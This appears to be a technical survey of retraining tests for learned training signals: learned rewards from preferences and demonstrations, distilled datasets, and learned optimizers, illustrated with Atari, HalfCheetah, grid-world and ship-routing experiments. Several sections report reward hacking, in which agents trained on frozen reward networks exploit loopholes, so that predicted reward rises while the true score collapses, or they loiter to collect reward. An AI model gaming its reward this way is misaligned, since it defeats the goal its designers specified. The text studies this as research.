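# Testing learned rewards and other training signals by retraining new learners on them

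## What a learned training signal is and what retraining tests

A learned training signal is anything produced by learning and then used to train another model. It can be a reward function fitted to human judgments, a small synthetic dataset, a set of labels from a trained network, or a rule for updating a network's weights. Researchers develop such a signal with one particular model, algorithm and optimizer, together called the source learner, and it may not work with others. A retraining test checks this by freezing the signal, training newly initialized models on it, and scoring them by a measure that does not come from the signal.

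An experiment with Atari games shows why retraining tests are useful. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games without giving them the score (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, 2018). The agents first imitated an expert's play. An annotator then compared pairs of short clips of each agent's play, a neural network learned to predict a reward from the comparisons, and the agent trained on the predicted reward. In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with more points. The agent and reward network trained together for 50 million steps, and in several games this went well. In Private Eye, with extra labels generated from the demonstrations, the agents averaged about 52,000 points, compared with 42,500 for the same algorithm trained on the true score.

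The researchers then took the reward network from the best run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This didn't help significantly in any game, even though a finished reward should make learning easier than a half-finished one. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the original ones. Their predicted reward rose while their game score collapsed, because they had found loopholes in the reward network.

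This was not apparent from the original agents' scores or from checking the learned reward directly. On play from the finished agents, predicted and true reward agreed reasonably well in most games, including Montezuma's Revenge. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) later found similar failures in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They call the retraining procedure "relearning".

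### Rewards learned from people

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step $t$ the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, the reward $r_t$. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less: $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

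For many tasks nobody can write the reward down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Their solution is to show a person two clips, each a second or two long, and ask which is better. If $\hat r$ is the reward network and $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the clips, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the person prefers the first:

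$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here $o$ and $a$ are the observations and actions in each clip. Fitting $\hat r$ is ordinary supervised learning that minimizes the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the choices people made. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two sums. A clip whose predicted rewards add up to 2 more than the other's should be preferred about 88% of the time. So if the clips have equal length, adding a constant to every reward changes no prediction, and a high predicted return means little on its own.

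Inverse reinforcement learning uses an expert's demonstrations, instead of comparisons, to infer a reward that the expert's behaviour would maximize. But Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many different rewards fit the same behaviour equally well.

### Distilled datasets and learned update rules

Dataset distillation compresses a training set into a few synthetic examples. In *Dataset Distillation*, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018) replaced the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ten synthetic ones. A small image classifier trained on those ten reached 94% accuracy on real test digits, compared with 99% when trained on the full set. That result holds for one fixed set of starting weights, which the researchers knew when they made the images.

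A learned update rule replaces part of the training algorithm itself. For example, a learned optimizer computes each change to a network's weights with a small neural network, trained over many practice tasks, instead of a hand-designed formula such as Adam's. In reinforcement learning, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, learned a rule that determines both how an agent changes its policy and what else it learns to predict. The rule's inputs include the reward, the probability of the chosen action and the agent's own predictions, but never the raw observation or the identity of the action, so agents of any architecture can use it in any environment. Some earlier methods did not separate the agent from the algorithm, and what they learned was specific to one agent architecture.

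### A common notation

Let $s$ be the frozen signal and $A$ a learner, which consists of an architecture, an algorithm and an optimizer. If $s$ is itself an update rule, $A$ is the rest of the learner. $T_A(s)$ is the model that results from training $A$ on $s$ from new random weights. *A Comprehensive Survey of Dataset Distillation* (Lei and Tao, 2023) uses a similar expression, $\mathrm{alg}(\mathcal S, \theta^{(0)})$, for the weights that an algorithm reaches from dataset $\mathcal S$ and starting weights $\theta^{(0)}$. The independent criterion $V$, such as the true game score or accuracy on real test images, scores $T_A(s)$ and must not come from $s$. In the Atari experiment, the new agents looked excellent when judged by the frozen reward.

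Raw scores are hard to compare across learners, since a large network may beat a small one on any signal. The remedy is to place each score between a floor $F_A$, which the same learner reaches with an uninformative signal, and a ceiling $C_A$, which it reaches with the best signal available:

$$n_A(s) = \frac{V(T_A(s)) - F_A}{C_A - F_A}$$

with $V$ averaged over several random starts. If $A_0$ is the source learner's design and $B$ is a held-out learner, one whose architecture, algorithm or optimizer played no part in producing $s$, then the transfer gap is

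$$\text{gap}(s; B) = n_{A_0}(s) - n_B(s).$$

Both terms use fresh learners, not the co-trained agent, which trained while the reward was still changing. The Atari failures are therefore not transfer gaps, because the signal already failed with a fresh copy of the source learner, before anyone changed the learner's design. A small gap also doesn't prove that a signal is good. If $n_{A_0}(s)$ and $n_B(s)$ are both 0.1, the gap is zero but the signal is close to useless.

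Wang and colleagues trained networks on a hundred distilled images and tested them on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. A network with known starting weights reached 54% accuracy, while networks with unknown starting weights reached 37%. The researchers optimized a separate set of images for each condition, so the difference doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost when the same images are used to train new networks.

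### How the source learner gets into the signal

One way a learned reward can come to depend on the agent it was trained with is through the data. In Christiano and colleagues' method, people compare clips of the agent's own play, so the reward network learns about the situations that this agent gets into and little about others. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, none covered the agent's later play, and agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and rallied endlessly. McKinney and colleagues built a grid world with two rooms in which the co-trained agent mostly stayed in the inner one. Few comparisons covered the outer room, and the reward network could give spuriously high values there. This did the co-trained agent little harm, but some new agents trained on the same reward ended up with returns near zero.

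The same dependence is useful while training continues. When an agent exploits a loophole in the reward, the annotator sees clips of it and marks them down, and the reward network improves. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only after they froze the reward.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is an extreme case of this dependence. It trains a discriminator to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's, and rewards the agent for actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Once the agent matches the expert, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action. This makes it unsuitable as a reward, as Fu and colleagues point out, because a new agent would learn nothing from it.

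A second route runs through the learner's updates. Wang and colleagues start from weights $\theta_0$, take one gradient step on the synthetic images $\tilde x$,

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \tilde\eta \nabla \ell(\tilde x, \theta_0),$$

and then adjust the pixels, along with the learning rate $\tilde\eta$, so that $\theta_1$ has a low loss on the real data. The pixels are thus a solution to a problem that has $\theta_0$ in it. Images made for one $\theta_0$ often look like random noise, and they train networks with other starting weights poorly. *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation* (2019) gives the same explanation: the samples hold information about the initialization as well as about the dataset.

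For linear regression Wang and colleagues work out how strong the effect is. Take $M$ synthetic examples with $D$ input features each, as the rows of a matrix $\tilde d$, with targets $\tilde t$. One gradient step gives

$$\theta_1 = \left(I - \tfrac{\tilde\eta}{M}\tilde d^{\top}\tilde d\right)\theta_0 + \tfrac{\tilde\eta}{M}\tilde d^{\top}\tilde t.$$

If the real data have a single best solution, $\theta_1$ can equal it for every $\theta_0$ only when the bracket is zero. That requires $\tilde d^{\top}\tilde d$ to have full rank, so $M \geq D$. With fewer examples than features, $\theta_1$ always depends on the starting weights. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so ten images would be far too few.

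Real distillation uses nonlinear networks and usually many steps, so the bound does not apply directly. The usual way to remove dependence on the starting weights $\theta_0$ is to draw them at random during distillation and minimize the average loss. Wang and colleagues report that the resulting images work well on unseen starting weights from the same distribution. Oh and colleagues also average over initial weights, and over environments, when they optimize their update rule. Averaging removes dependence only on what varies, so a dataset distilled over thousands of random starts of one architecture can still depend on that architecture.

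The remaining route is weight inheritance, in which the signal's network starts as a copy of the learner's. This could shorten training, since an Atari agent and its reward network both have to learn to interpret the same screen. Ibarz and colleagues tried copying weights from the policy into the reward model, and also sharing weights between the two. Both destabilized training, so their work offers no evidence on how such a reward would treat a new agent. With language models, developers often build the reward model from the same pretrained model as the policy, so the two share a lineage, meaning the base model and later training stages that each came from. One plausible worry is that both will miss a difference their shared ancestor never learned to represent.

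### New initialization, new design, new environment

"Does the signal work for a new learner?" can mean three things, and the answers can differ.

The mildest change is a new initialization, which keeps the architecture and algorithm but starts from new random weights. Ibarz and colleagues tested this on Atari games, and McKinney and colleagues tested it on HalfCheetah. Such a test requires both freezing the signal and restarting the learner. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), agents trained on a frozen reward model matched the oracle baseline on the true objective in five of seven tasks. This does not rebut the Atari result, because those agents continued from their earlier training, in the region where the reward model had its data. The experiment did not test how a new learner would do with the frozen reward.

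A new design changes the architecture, the algorithm or the optimizer. Learned optimizers provide an early example of failure on a new architecture. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016) describes an optimizer trained on a small network with sigmoid activations, which are smooth S-shaped functions. The optimizer still worked when the network had twice as many hidden units or an extra layer, but it failed when the network used ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017) reports a similar failure. On a sigmoid network, one learned optimizer reached a loss of 0.24, compared with 0.31 for Adam and 0.29 for another learned optimizer. On the ReLU version, its loss was 1.05, compared with 0.28 for Adam and 0.27 for the other learned optimizer. Choosing among the three by their loss on the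 sigmoid network would therefore have selected the one that failed on the ReLU network.

Such failures have kept learned optimizers out of wide use, according to *Celo2* (2026), though they are no longer typical. Its optimizer took 4.5 GPU-hours to train and scales to a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than its practice tasks. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports an optimizer trained on short image-classification runs that also works on language models and graph networks without retraining. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, still find that learned optimizers often cannot compete with hand-designed ones, and attribute this to practice runs that are too short.

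A new environment is a different matter again, and a reward can pass both of the other tests and fail this one. Fu and colleagues show why. Take a true reward $r$ and any function $\Phi$ of the state, and define

$$\hat r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$. The best policy under $\hat r$ is the same as under $r$, so in the original environment any competent learner, of any design, should do well on it. But an algorithm may learn $\hat r$ as a function of state and action alone, with the usual next state built in. Move a wall, and the same action leads somewhere else, while the reward still favours the old path.

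They tested this with a maze whose opening moved to the other side, and with a simulated four-legged "ant" that lost the use of two legs. A version of their method whose reward depends only on the state got the disabled ant moving, with a mean score of 130 over five runs. Training on the true reward gave 316, and training on rewards from an older method gave scores below −40. Disabling the legs changed the environment rather than the learner, because reinforcement learning treats the body as part of the environment, and the policy-training algorithm stayed the same.

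Some experiments change several things at once. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) discovered an update rule on 57 Atari games, then used it to train new agents in unseen environments and also agents with far more parameters than those used for discovery. Success in such an experiment is evidence that the rule works under each of the changes, but finding the cause of a failure would require separate runs.

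### When the test is unnecessary

Retraining is unnecessary if the co-trained agent already behaves well enough, will be used only in the environment it trained in, and is the only thing anyone will keep. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but add that such a method learns a policy and not really a reward; the reward network was only a training aid. Retraining is also unnecessary for ten distilled digits that are always used with the starting weights they were made for, because how they would train another network has no practical importance.

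The exemption from retraining tests no longer applies once someone plans to use the signal again. McKinney and colleagues give the example of training a new policy with a stronger algorithm or a different architecture. Another example is publishing a distilled dataset for others to train on. The exemption also doesn't cover claims that a learned reward captures what people wanted, since the co-trained agent's good behaviour does not establish that.

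## Freezing a learned reward and training a new agent

A retraining test of a learned reward has six steps:

1. Learn the reward in the usual way, and keep the agent that trained with it.
2. Freeze the reward network's weights and the constants that rescale its output.
3. Initialize a new agent with random weights and no stored experience.
4. Train the new agent on the frozen reward.
5. Score it by the true reward, which it never receives.
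6. Compare its score with the co-trained agent's.

Most of these tests use simulators, where the experimenter knows the true reward and can hide it from the agent. Even then, each step of the test can distort the result.

The experimenter must first choose which reward to freeze. Ibarz and colleagues used the reward from the most successful of three runs on each Atari game. This choice favours the learned reward, so it's hard to attribute the failures in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye to picking a bad run. A success would have been less informative, because it would have applied only to the best of three runs.

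Experimenters who freeze a reward network's weights still have to choose how to scale its output. Ibarz and colleagues treat the scale of a reward learned from comparisons as arbitrary. Every 100,000 agent steps, they rescaled the network's output to have mean zero and standard deviation 0.05 over the labelled clips. They chose 0.05 by experiment because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to reward scale. A new agent that receives the raw output may therefore fail even if the reward favours the right behaviour. In their grid worlds, McKinney and colleagues froze the normalization along with the network. In HalfCheetah, they passed the raw output through a separate layer that by default keeps re-estimating the scale as the new agent trains. This keeps the rewards in a workable range, but the agent may get different rewards for the same action early and late in training.

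Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does adding a constant if all episodes have the same length. But if the agent can end an episode, adding 1 to the reward at each step encourages it to delay the end, and subtracting 1 encourages it to finish quickly. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine this constant. Ibarz and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding lost lives and the ends of episodes from the agent, which turned each game into one continuous episode.

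The new agent needs to be trained from scratch, since a good starting policy can make a weak reward look effective. In *DrS*, Mu, Liu and Su (2024) learned rewards for robot manipulation and also kept the policy produced during reward learning. When they fine-tuned that policy on new objects, it improved quickly at first under all three rewards they tried, including a sparse reward with which agents trained from scratch had only limited success.

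If training stops too early, the agent may not have found the reward's loopholes yet, or it may score poorly only because it has learned too little. Recording predicted and true return throughout training helps to distinguish a bad reward from an undertrained agent. In the failed Atari runs, the predicted return rose as the game score collapsed, whereas an agent that has learned too little will usually be low on both. Reporting the best true score from any point in training would hide a collapse, and someone who has only the learned reward couldn't tell when that score occurred.

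The co-trained agent is also an imperfect baseline, because it trained on a changing reward, perhaps for a different number of steps, and may have failed for reasons unrelated to the reward. Lower and upper reference scores for the new agent make the comparison easier to interpret.

### Better agents and worse rewards in HalfCheetah

Ibarz and colleagues covered retraining in half a page, while McKinney and colleagues wrote a whole paper on it and looked for conditions that reduce or worsen the failures.

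The main experiment used HalfCheetah, where the true reward rises with the robot's forward speed and falls with the size of its actions. A program labelled pairs of 50-step segments by sampling preferences from a Bradley-Terry model that used the true reward. Each run collected 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds. The reward network had two hidden layers of 256 units and took the observation, action and next observation as input. The agent learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past experience and reuses it many times.

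The researchers varied how long the agent trained during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million total steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. They ran reward learning ten times for each setting, then froze each learned reward and trained five new agents on it. This gave 50 new agents per setting, though agents that share a reward are not independent tests of the method.

With more training, the co-trained agent's true return rose but the new agents' true return fell. Choosing the training length based on the co-trained agent's return would have selected the worst reward for retraining.

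McKinney and colleagues looked for the cause in the comparisons. In an example run with 8 million steps, the agent ran well for much of reward learning, so the program mostly compared segments with high true reward. In an example run with 1 million steps, the segments' true rewards were spread more evenly. A new agent starts out moving at random, and the 8-million-step reward network had been trained on little of that behaviour or of the transition from bad running to good. The researchers suggest that the network overfits the high-reward region and then guides new agents poorly.

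This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. A direct test would add comparisons of poor running to the 8-million-step dataset and change nothing else. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) offers some support. It found that leading methods for inferring rewards from demonstrations overfit the demonstrations and give little useful guidance in states the demonstrations do not cover.

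The effect was also absent in a smaller environment, a 10x10 grid where the agent starts in the lower left corner and earns 10 for reaching the lower right. Longer training at first improved both the co-trained agents and the new ones, then made little difference. The new agents scored slightly higher than the co-trained ones, with no significant decline at long training times.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that such a small grid leaves little room for a gradual decline. Either the first agent finds the best policy for the current reward in every round, so a new agent can only match it, or the first agent explores too little and reward learning fails altogether. It may matter as much that, in the grids, they computed a near-optimal policy for the frozen reward directly instead of training the new agent by trial and error. A computed policy has no early training phase, so a reward that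 guides untrained agents poorly could not hurt it. If poor early guidance causes the failure in HalfCheetah, the null result in the grids is roughly what one would expect.

### Why averaging several reward networks helped

A computed policy can still be misled by states where the learned reward is far too high. McKinney and colleagues studied this in the two-room world, a 20x20 grid with two halves joined by a gap two cells wide. True rewards range from −1 to +10, and the agent earns reward by staying in the inner half. Over 20 runs with a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the co-trained agents and almost as many did much worse.

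The researchers then replaced the single network with an ensemble of five, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. They normalized the members' outputs separately and used the mean as the reward. With the ensemble, every new policy did at least as well as its co-trained agent. The co-trained agents' performance hardly changed, so someone comparing only their scores would have had no reason to prefer the ensemble.

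The ensemble works by shrinking accidental errors. With so few comparisons from the outer room, each network's values there depend largely on chance, and the computed policy will go to any outer cell that looks better than the inner room. Suppose network $i$ has error $c + e_i$ in such a cell, where $c$ is common to all members and the $e_i$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The mean of $n$ networks has error

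$$c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i,$$

and the variance of the second term is $\sigma^2/n$. Five members cut its standard deviation by about 55%. The shared error $c$ stays the same however many members there are.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) tested ensembles of reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers. Ensembles beat single reward models, and they generalized better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members made similar mistakes.

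*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares combining the reward models' scores by taking their mean with two more cautious rules, which take the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement. In the first test, which generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the cautious rules prevented overoptimization, while the mean failed to prevent it when a quarter of the labels were wrong. When reinforcement learning trained the model on the scores, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also took a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

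According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), ensembles are sure to work if their members' errors are unbiased. The true reward of the trained model then approaches the best achievable value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Members fine-tuned from one base model often violate this condition because their errors are correlated. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that different random seeds do not guarantee different errors.

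McKinney and colleagues trained five networks with the same architecture on resamples of the same pool of comparisons. The ensemble added no information about the outer room, but it made a large accidental value there less likely. They reported no ensemble results for HalfCheetah, where the proposed cause is different. They also warn that what helps in small experiments may not help in larger ones.

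### What to freeze when the reward comes from demonstrations

The choice of what to freeze is less obvious with adversarial methods such as GAIL, whose ideal discriminator settles at 0.5 once the agent matches the expert. Fu and colleagues get around this by building the agent's policy $\pi$ into the discriminator:

$$D = \frac{1}{1 + \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{-f(s,a,s')}}$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state and $f$ a learned function. The co-trained agent's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log \pi$. When $D$ reaches 0.5, this reward is zero everywhere, but $f$ equals $\log \pi$ and still contains information about which actions the expert prefers. So the experimenter should freeze $f$, or a part of it, and discard $D$.

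If nothing restricts $f$, it converges to the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the expert's usual behaviour in the training environment. A new agent in the same environment can use that, but it mostly learns to copy the expert. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two learned parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The part $h$ absorbs the shaping terms that leave the best policy unchanged, and the new agent trains only on $g$. The paper proves that if the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the best $g$ is the true reward plus a constant. It also proves that a reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state. However, a $g$ that depends only on the state cannot represent a penalty on actions, such as the one in HalfCheetah.

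Mu and colleagues solve the vanishing signal in another way. Their discriminators distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, and that difference remains however good the agent gets. For a task with several stages, they train one discriminator per stage and define the reward as

$$R(s') = k + \tfrac{1}{3}\tanh\big(D_k(s')\big),$$

where $k$ is the number of the current stage and $D_k$ the output of its discriminator. Reaching a later stage always pays more than doing well in an earlier one.

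A pick-and-place reward was learned on 74 objects, then frozen and used to train new agents on 1,600 other objects. Similarly, a reward learned on 10 faucets was reused on 50 others. In both tasks the new agents did about as well as agents trained on rewards hand-written by experts. Using the stage number alone as the reward, without the learned discriminators, had limited success, so the discriminators helped. The stages were also essential, since a version with only one stage failed to train new agents. GAIL's reward was not reusable even with the stage information.

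### A repaired reward that fails under longer training

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a reward that a person wrote and got partly wrong. In one task, a program gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and the written reward puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health. The method adds a learned correction to the written reward. It trains a policy on the corrected reward, compares its behaviour with a reference policy's, updates the correction and repeats. A program uses the true reward to supply the preferences for these comparisons.

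Citing McKinney and colleagues' result, they then trained new agents from scratch on the repaired rewards, with different random seeds. The new agents performed near-optimally in all three simulations (traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring). Preference-based rewards can therefore still work for agents with a different initialization. However, the repaired rewards started from a written reward that already contained some information about the task, an advantage McKinney and colleagues' networks did not have.

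The researchers also trained the new agents for longer than the policies had trained during the repair. Results improved in the pandemic simulation and stayed the same or improved in traffic control, but performance in glucose monitoring eventually deteriorated. One likely reason is that longer training led the agent to behaviour that policies could not reach within the original number of steps, so the comparisons had not covered it.

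One recommendation is to train a new agent for as many steps as the repair used. This is sensible if the agent uses the same algorithm and settings as the repair, but not if it uses a different algorithm, because one that learns more from each step could reach the untested behaviour in the same number of steps.

### New agents that beat the co-trained one

In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) inferred rewards from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, and at each step an agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put. They froze each reward and trained new agents on it for 200 rounds of 64 voyages, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's recent behaviour.

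Because the true reward behind a real captain's decisions is unknown, the agent was scored on how often it reached its destination within 512 steps, averaged over the last fifth of training. The table gives the mean over three seeds, with the standard deviation where the paper reports one.

| Agent | Voyages that reach the destination |
|---|---|
| Random valid moves | 8.9% |
| Co-trained agent, nonlinear reward with a context for each vessel | 4.2% ± 1.5 |
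| New agents, the same reward frozen | 59.2% ± 5.2 |
| New agents, nonlinear reward shared by all vessels | 59.1% ± 1.1 |
| New agents, state-only reward in Fu and colleagues' form | 80.9% ± 6.1 |
| New agents, GAIL discriminator | 61.7% ± 10.6 |
| New agents, linear reward | 17.5% |

The co-trained agent did worse than random movement, but new agents trained on the reward learned alongside it reached the destination in most voyages, despite having 12,800 training voyages compared with its 32,000. A plausible explanation is that the co-trained agent was learning from a reward that kept changing. Judging the reward by the co-trained agent's performance would have led the researchers to discard a usable reward, whereas in Atari and HalfCheetah it made the reward look better than it was.

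The GAIL result is surprising given Fu and colleagues' argument and Mu and colleagues' failure to reuse GAIL's reward. But Fu and colleagues' argument applies to a discriminator that can no longer distinguish the agent from the expert, and real training may stop well before that point. The discriminator would then still contain some information, though how much would depend on when training stopped. Results varied fairly widely across seeds.

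With the linear reward, the share of voyages that reached the destination rose to 38.5% and then fell to 17.5%. The agents had learned to loiter in high-reward cells, because arriving ends the episode and stops further reward. Stopping the test at the peak would have given a success rate more than twice the final one.

An older implementation of the vessel-context method predicted ships' unseen moves better than any other reward model in the study, but new agents trained on its reward reached the destination in only 35% of voyages on average, with a standard deviation of 24 points. For one seed the figure was 9.3%, about the same as random movement. The reward's magnitude had grown into the thousands during learning. Adding shaping terms, which in theory leave the best policy unchanged, raised the average to 43%. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues conclude that the reward contained a usable signal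 but was badly scaled.

Reaching the destination is also a weak test of the learned reward. The new agents did so 59% of the time but took less direct routes than the real ships, so their success rate does not show that the reward captured what the crews cared about.

### Very few studies change the agent's design

McKinney and colleagues trained their new HalfCheetah agents with SAC and the same settings as the co-trained agents, changing only the initialization. They did not try a stronger algorithm or a different architecture. This makes the failures more serious, because the learned rewards did not work even for new agents of the same design as the co-trained ones. Success in this test would not show whether the rewards work for agents of other designs.

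Other studies also did not test whether a learned reward works with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Fu and colleagues changed the maze and the ant's body, but used trust region policy optimization for all their continuous-control tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used PPO for both the repair and the retraining, and Vaidheeswaran and colleagues used it for both the co-trained and the new agents. Mu and colleagues describe their rewards as independent of the reinforcement learning algorithm, but they used SAC throughout. Ibarz and colleagues note that reward learning works with two very different algorithms, their own and the one in Christiano and colleagues' earlier work. But each algorithm trained on rewards learned alongside it, and nobody trained either one on the other's rewards.

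*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests learned rewards across algorithms. It uses Fu and colleagues' method to learn rewards with either PPO or SAC, then trains new agents on them with either algorithm. Rewards learned with PPO worked best when the new agent was trained with SAC, and that agent did nearly as well as one trained with SAC on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC did poorly with both algorithms, so using the same algorithm for both steps did not ensure a good result.

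This is encouraging, but the experiment wasn't designed to isolate the effect of the algorithm, since the new agents also trained in a changed environment. The ceiling came only from SAC agents trained on the true reward. Without PPO agents trained the same way, we can't tell whether the PPO-learned reward suits SAC especially well or SAC is simply the better learner in those environments. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which uses the same procedure, gives practical reasons for combining the two algorithms: PPO recovers the reward more precisely and stably, while SAC needs less experience to train the new agent.

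The other examples involve rewards that researchers optimized specifically for training agents. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) reports that a reward learned with actor-critic agents could also train Q-learning agents. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) reports successful transfer between variants of Q-learning, one of which uses a different network architecture. Neither reward came from human preferences or demonstrations, and none of these studies tests a reward that did while changing only the new agent's architecture.

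In work by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt that McKinney and colleagues cite, larger policy networks trained on flawed, hand-written rewards sometimes earned more of the written reward and less of the true one. A learned reward could fail in the same way if it had loopholes that a larger network could find but the source learner could not. The HalfCheetah setup would be a good place to test this. The experimenters could train new agents on the ten frozen rewards from each setting, first with a larger network and then, separately, with PPO.

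## Choosing the learners: what distilled datasets show

Researchers who study learned rewards rarely change the new agent's design, but those who distill datasets routinely change the network's architecture. Retraining on a hundred small images takes little compute, and accuracy on real test images provides an independent criterion. The results from dataset distillation show how much the choice of learner can change a test's outcome.

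### Where the source network enters

Wang and colleagues' original method adjusts the synthetic images by differentiating through the training process, which becomes computationally demanding and unstable over many steps. Later methods use objectives that require less computation, and each uses the source network differently.

**Gradient matching** compares the training steps that real and synthetic images would cause. For each class $c$, a network with weights $\theta_t$ computes the gradient of its loss on real images $\mathcal D^c$ and on synthetic images $\mathcal S^c$. The method adjusts the synthetic images to reduce the distance $d$ between the two:

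$$\min_{\mathcal S} \sum_t \sum_c d\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal L_{\mathcal S^c}(\theta_t),\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal L_{\mathcal D^c}(\theta_t)\big)$$

*Improve Cross-Architecture Generalization on Dataset Distillation* (2024) reports that $d$ is usually the cosine distance. The gradients are taken with respect to the source network's weights. Another architecture has different weights, and the objective does not require its gradients to match.

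**Trajectory matching** compares many steps at once, because small errors in single steps can add up. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, introduced a version known as MTT. They first trained 200 networks on the real CIFAR images and saved each network's weights after every epoch. The method picks a saved point $\theta^*_t$, trains a copy of that network for $N$ steps on the synthetic images, and compares the result $\hat\theta_{t+N}$ with the weights that the original network reached after $M$ further updates on real data:

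$$\mathcal L = \frac{\|\hat\theta_{t+N} - \theta^*_{t+M}\|^2}{\|\theta^*_t - \theta^*_{t+M}\|^2}$$

It then adjusts the pixels, along with the learning rate for the $N$ steps, to reduce this loss. *Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching* (2023), whose method is called DATM, reports that as the number of synthetic images per class grows, matching late parts of the path becomes more useful and matching early parts tends to do harm. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025) describes other variants that flatten or straighten the paths, or vary their length. In all these variants, the paths run through the weights of a particular architecture.

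**Distribution matching** skips the training steps and compares the features that a network computes from real and synthetic images. It uses the source network only to extract features, so it depends less directly on any optimizer, though it still depends on how that network's architecture represents an image.

**Kernel methods** replace most of the training with a formula. If only a network's last layer is trained, with squared error, the best weights have an exact solution. Zhou, Nezhadarya and Ba (2022), in *Dataset Distillation using Neural Feature Regression*, use this in a method called FRePo. Let $f(X)$ be the features of images $X$, with $s$ for synthetic images and $t$ for real ones, and let $K_{ts} = f(X_t) f(X_s)^\top$. The predicted labels for the real images are

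$$\hat Y_t = K_{ts}(K_{ss} + \lambda I)^{-1} Y_s,$$

where $\lambda$ limits overfitting. FRePo adjusts the synthetic images $X_s$, and optionally their labels $Y_s$, to bring the predictions closer to the true labels. The source network enters through $f$. To avoid fitting a single $f$, FRePo draws from a pool of ten networks at different stages of training and replaces each one after 100 steps, but all ten have the same architecture. An earlier kernel method, KIP, uses the kernel of an infinitely wide network. Its images can therefore suit some widths better than others: in Cazenavette and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, they gave 62.7% accuracy with 1,024 filters per layer and 57.6% with 128.

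**Methods that separate synthesis from training** handle much larger datasets. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty-Aware Statistical Matching for Dataset Distillation*, describe the three stages of the approach, which began with a method called SRe²L. It first trains a teacher network on all the real data. It then freezes the teacher and adjusts the synthetic images to minimize

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda \sum_\ell \left( \|\mu_\ell - \bar\mu_\ell\|_2 + \|\sigma^2_\ell - \bar\sigma^2_\ell\|_2 \right).$$

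The first term makes the teacher classify the images correctly. The second applies to the teacher's batch normalization layers, which rescale features by their mean and variance over a batch. At each such layer $\ell$, this term pulls the synthetic batch's mean $\mu_\ell$ and variance $\sigma^2_\ell$ towards the averages $\bar\mu_\ell$ and $\bar\sigma^2_\ell$ that the teacher stored during training. Finally, the teacher gives each image a soft label, so it shapes both the images and their labels.

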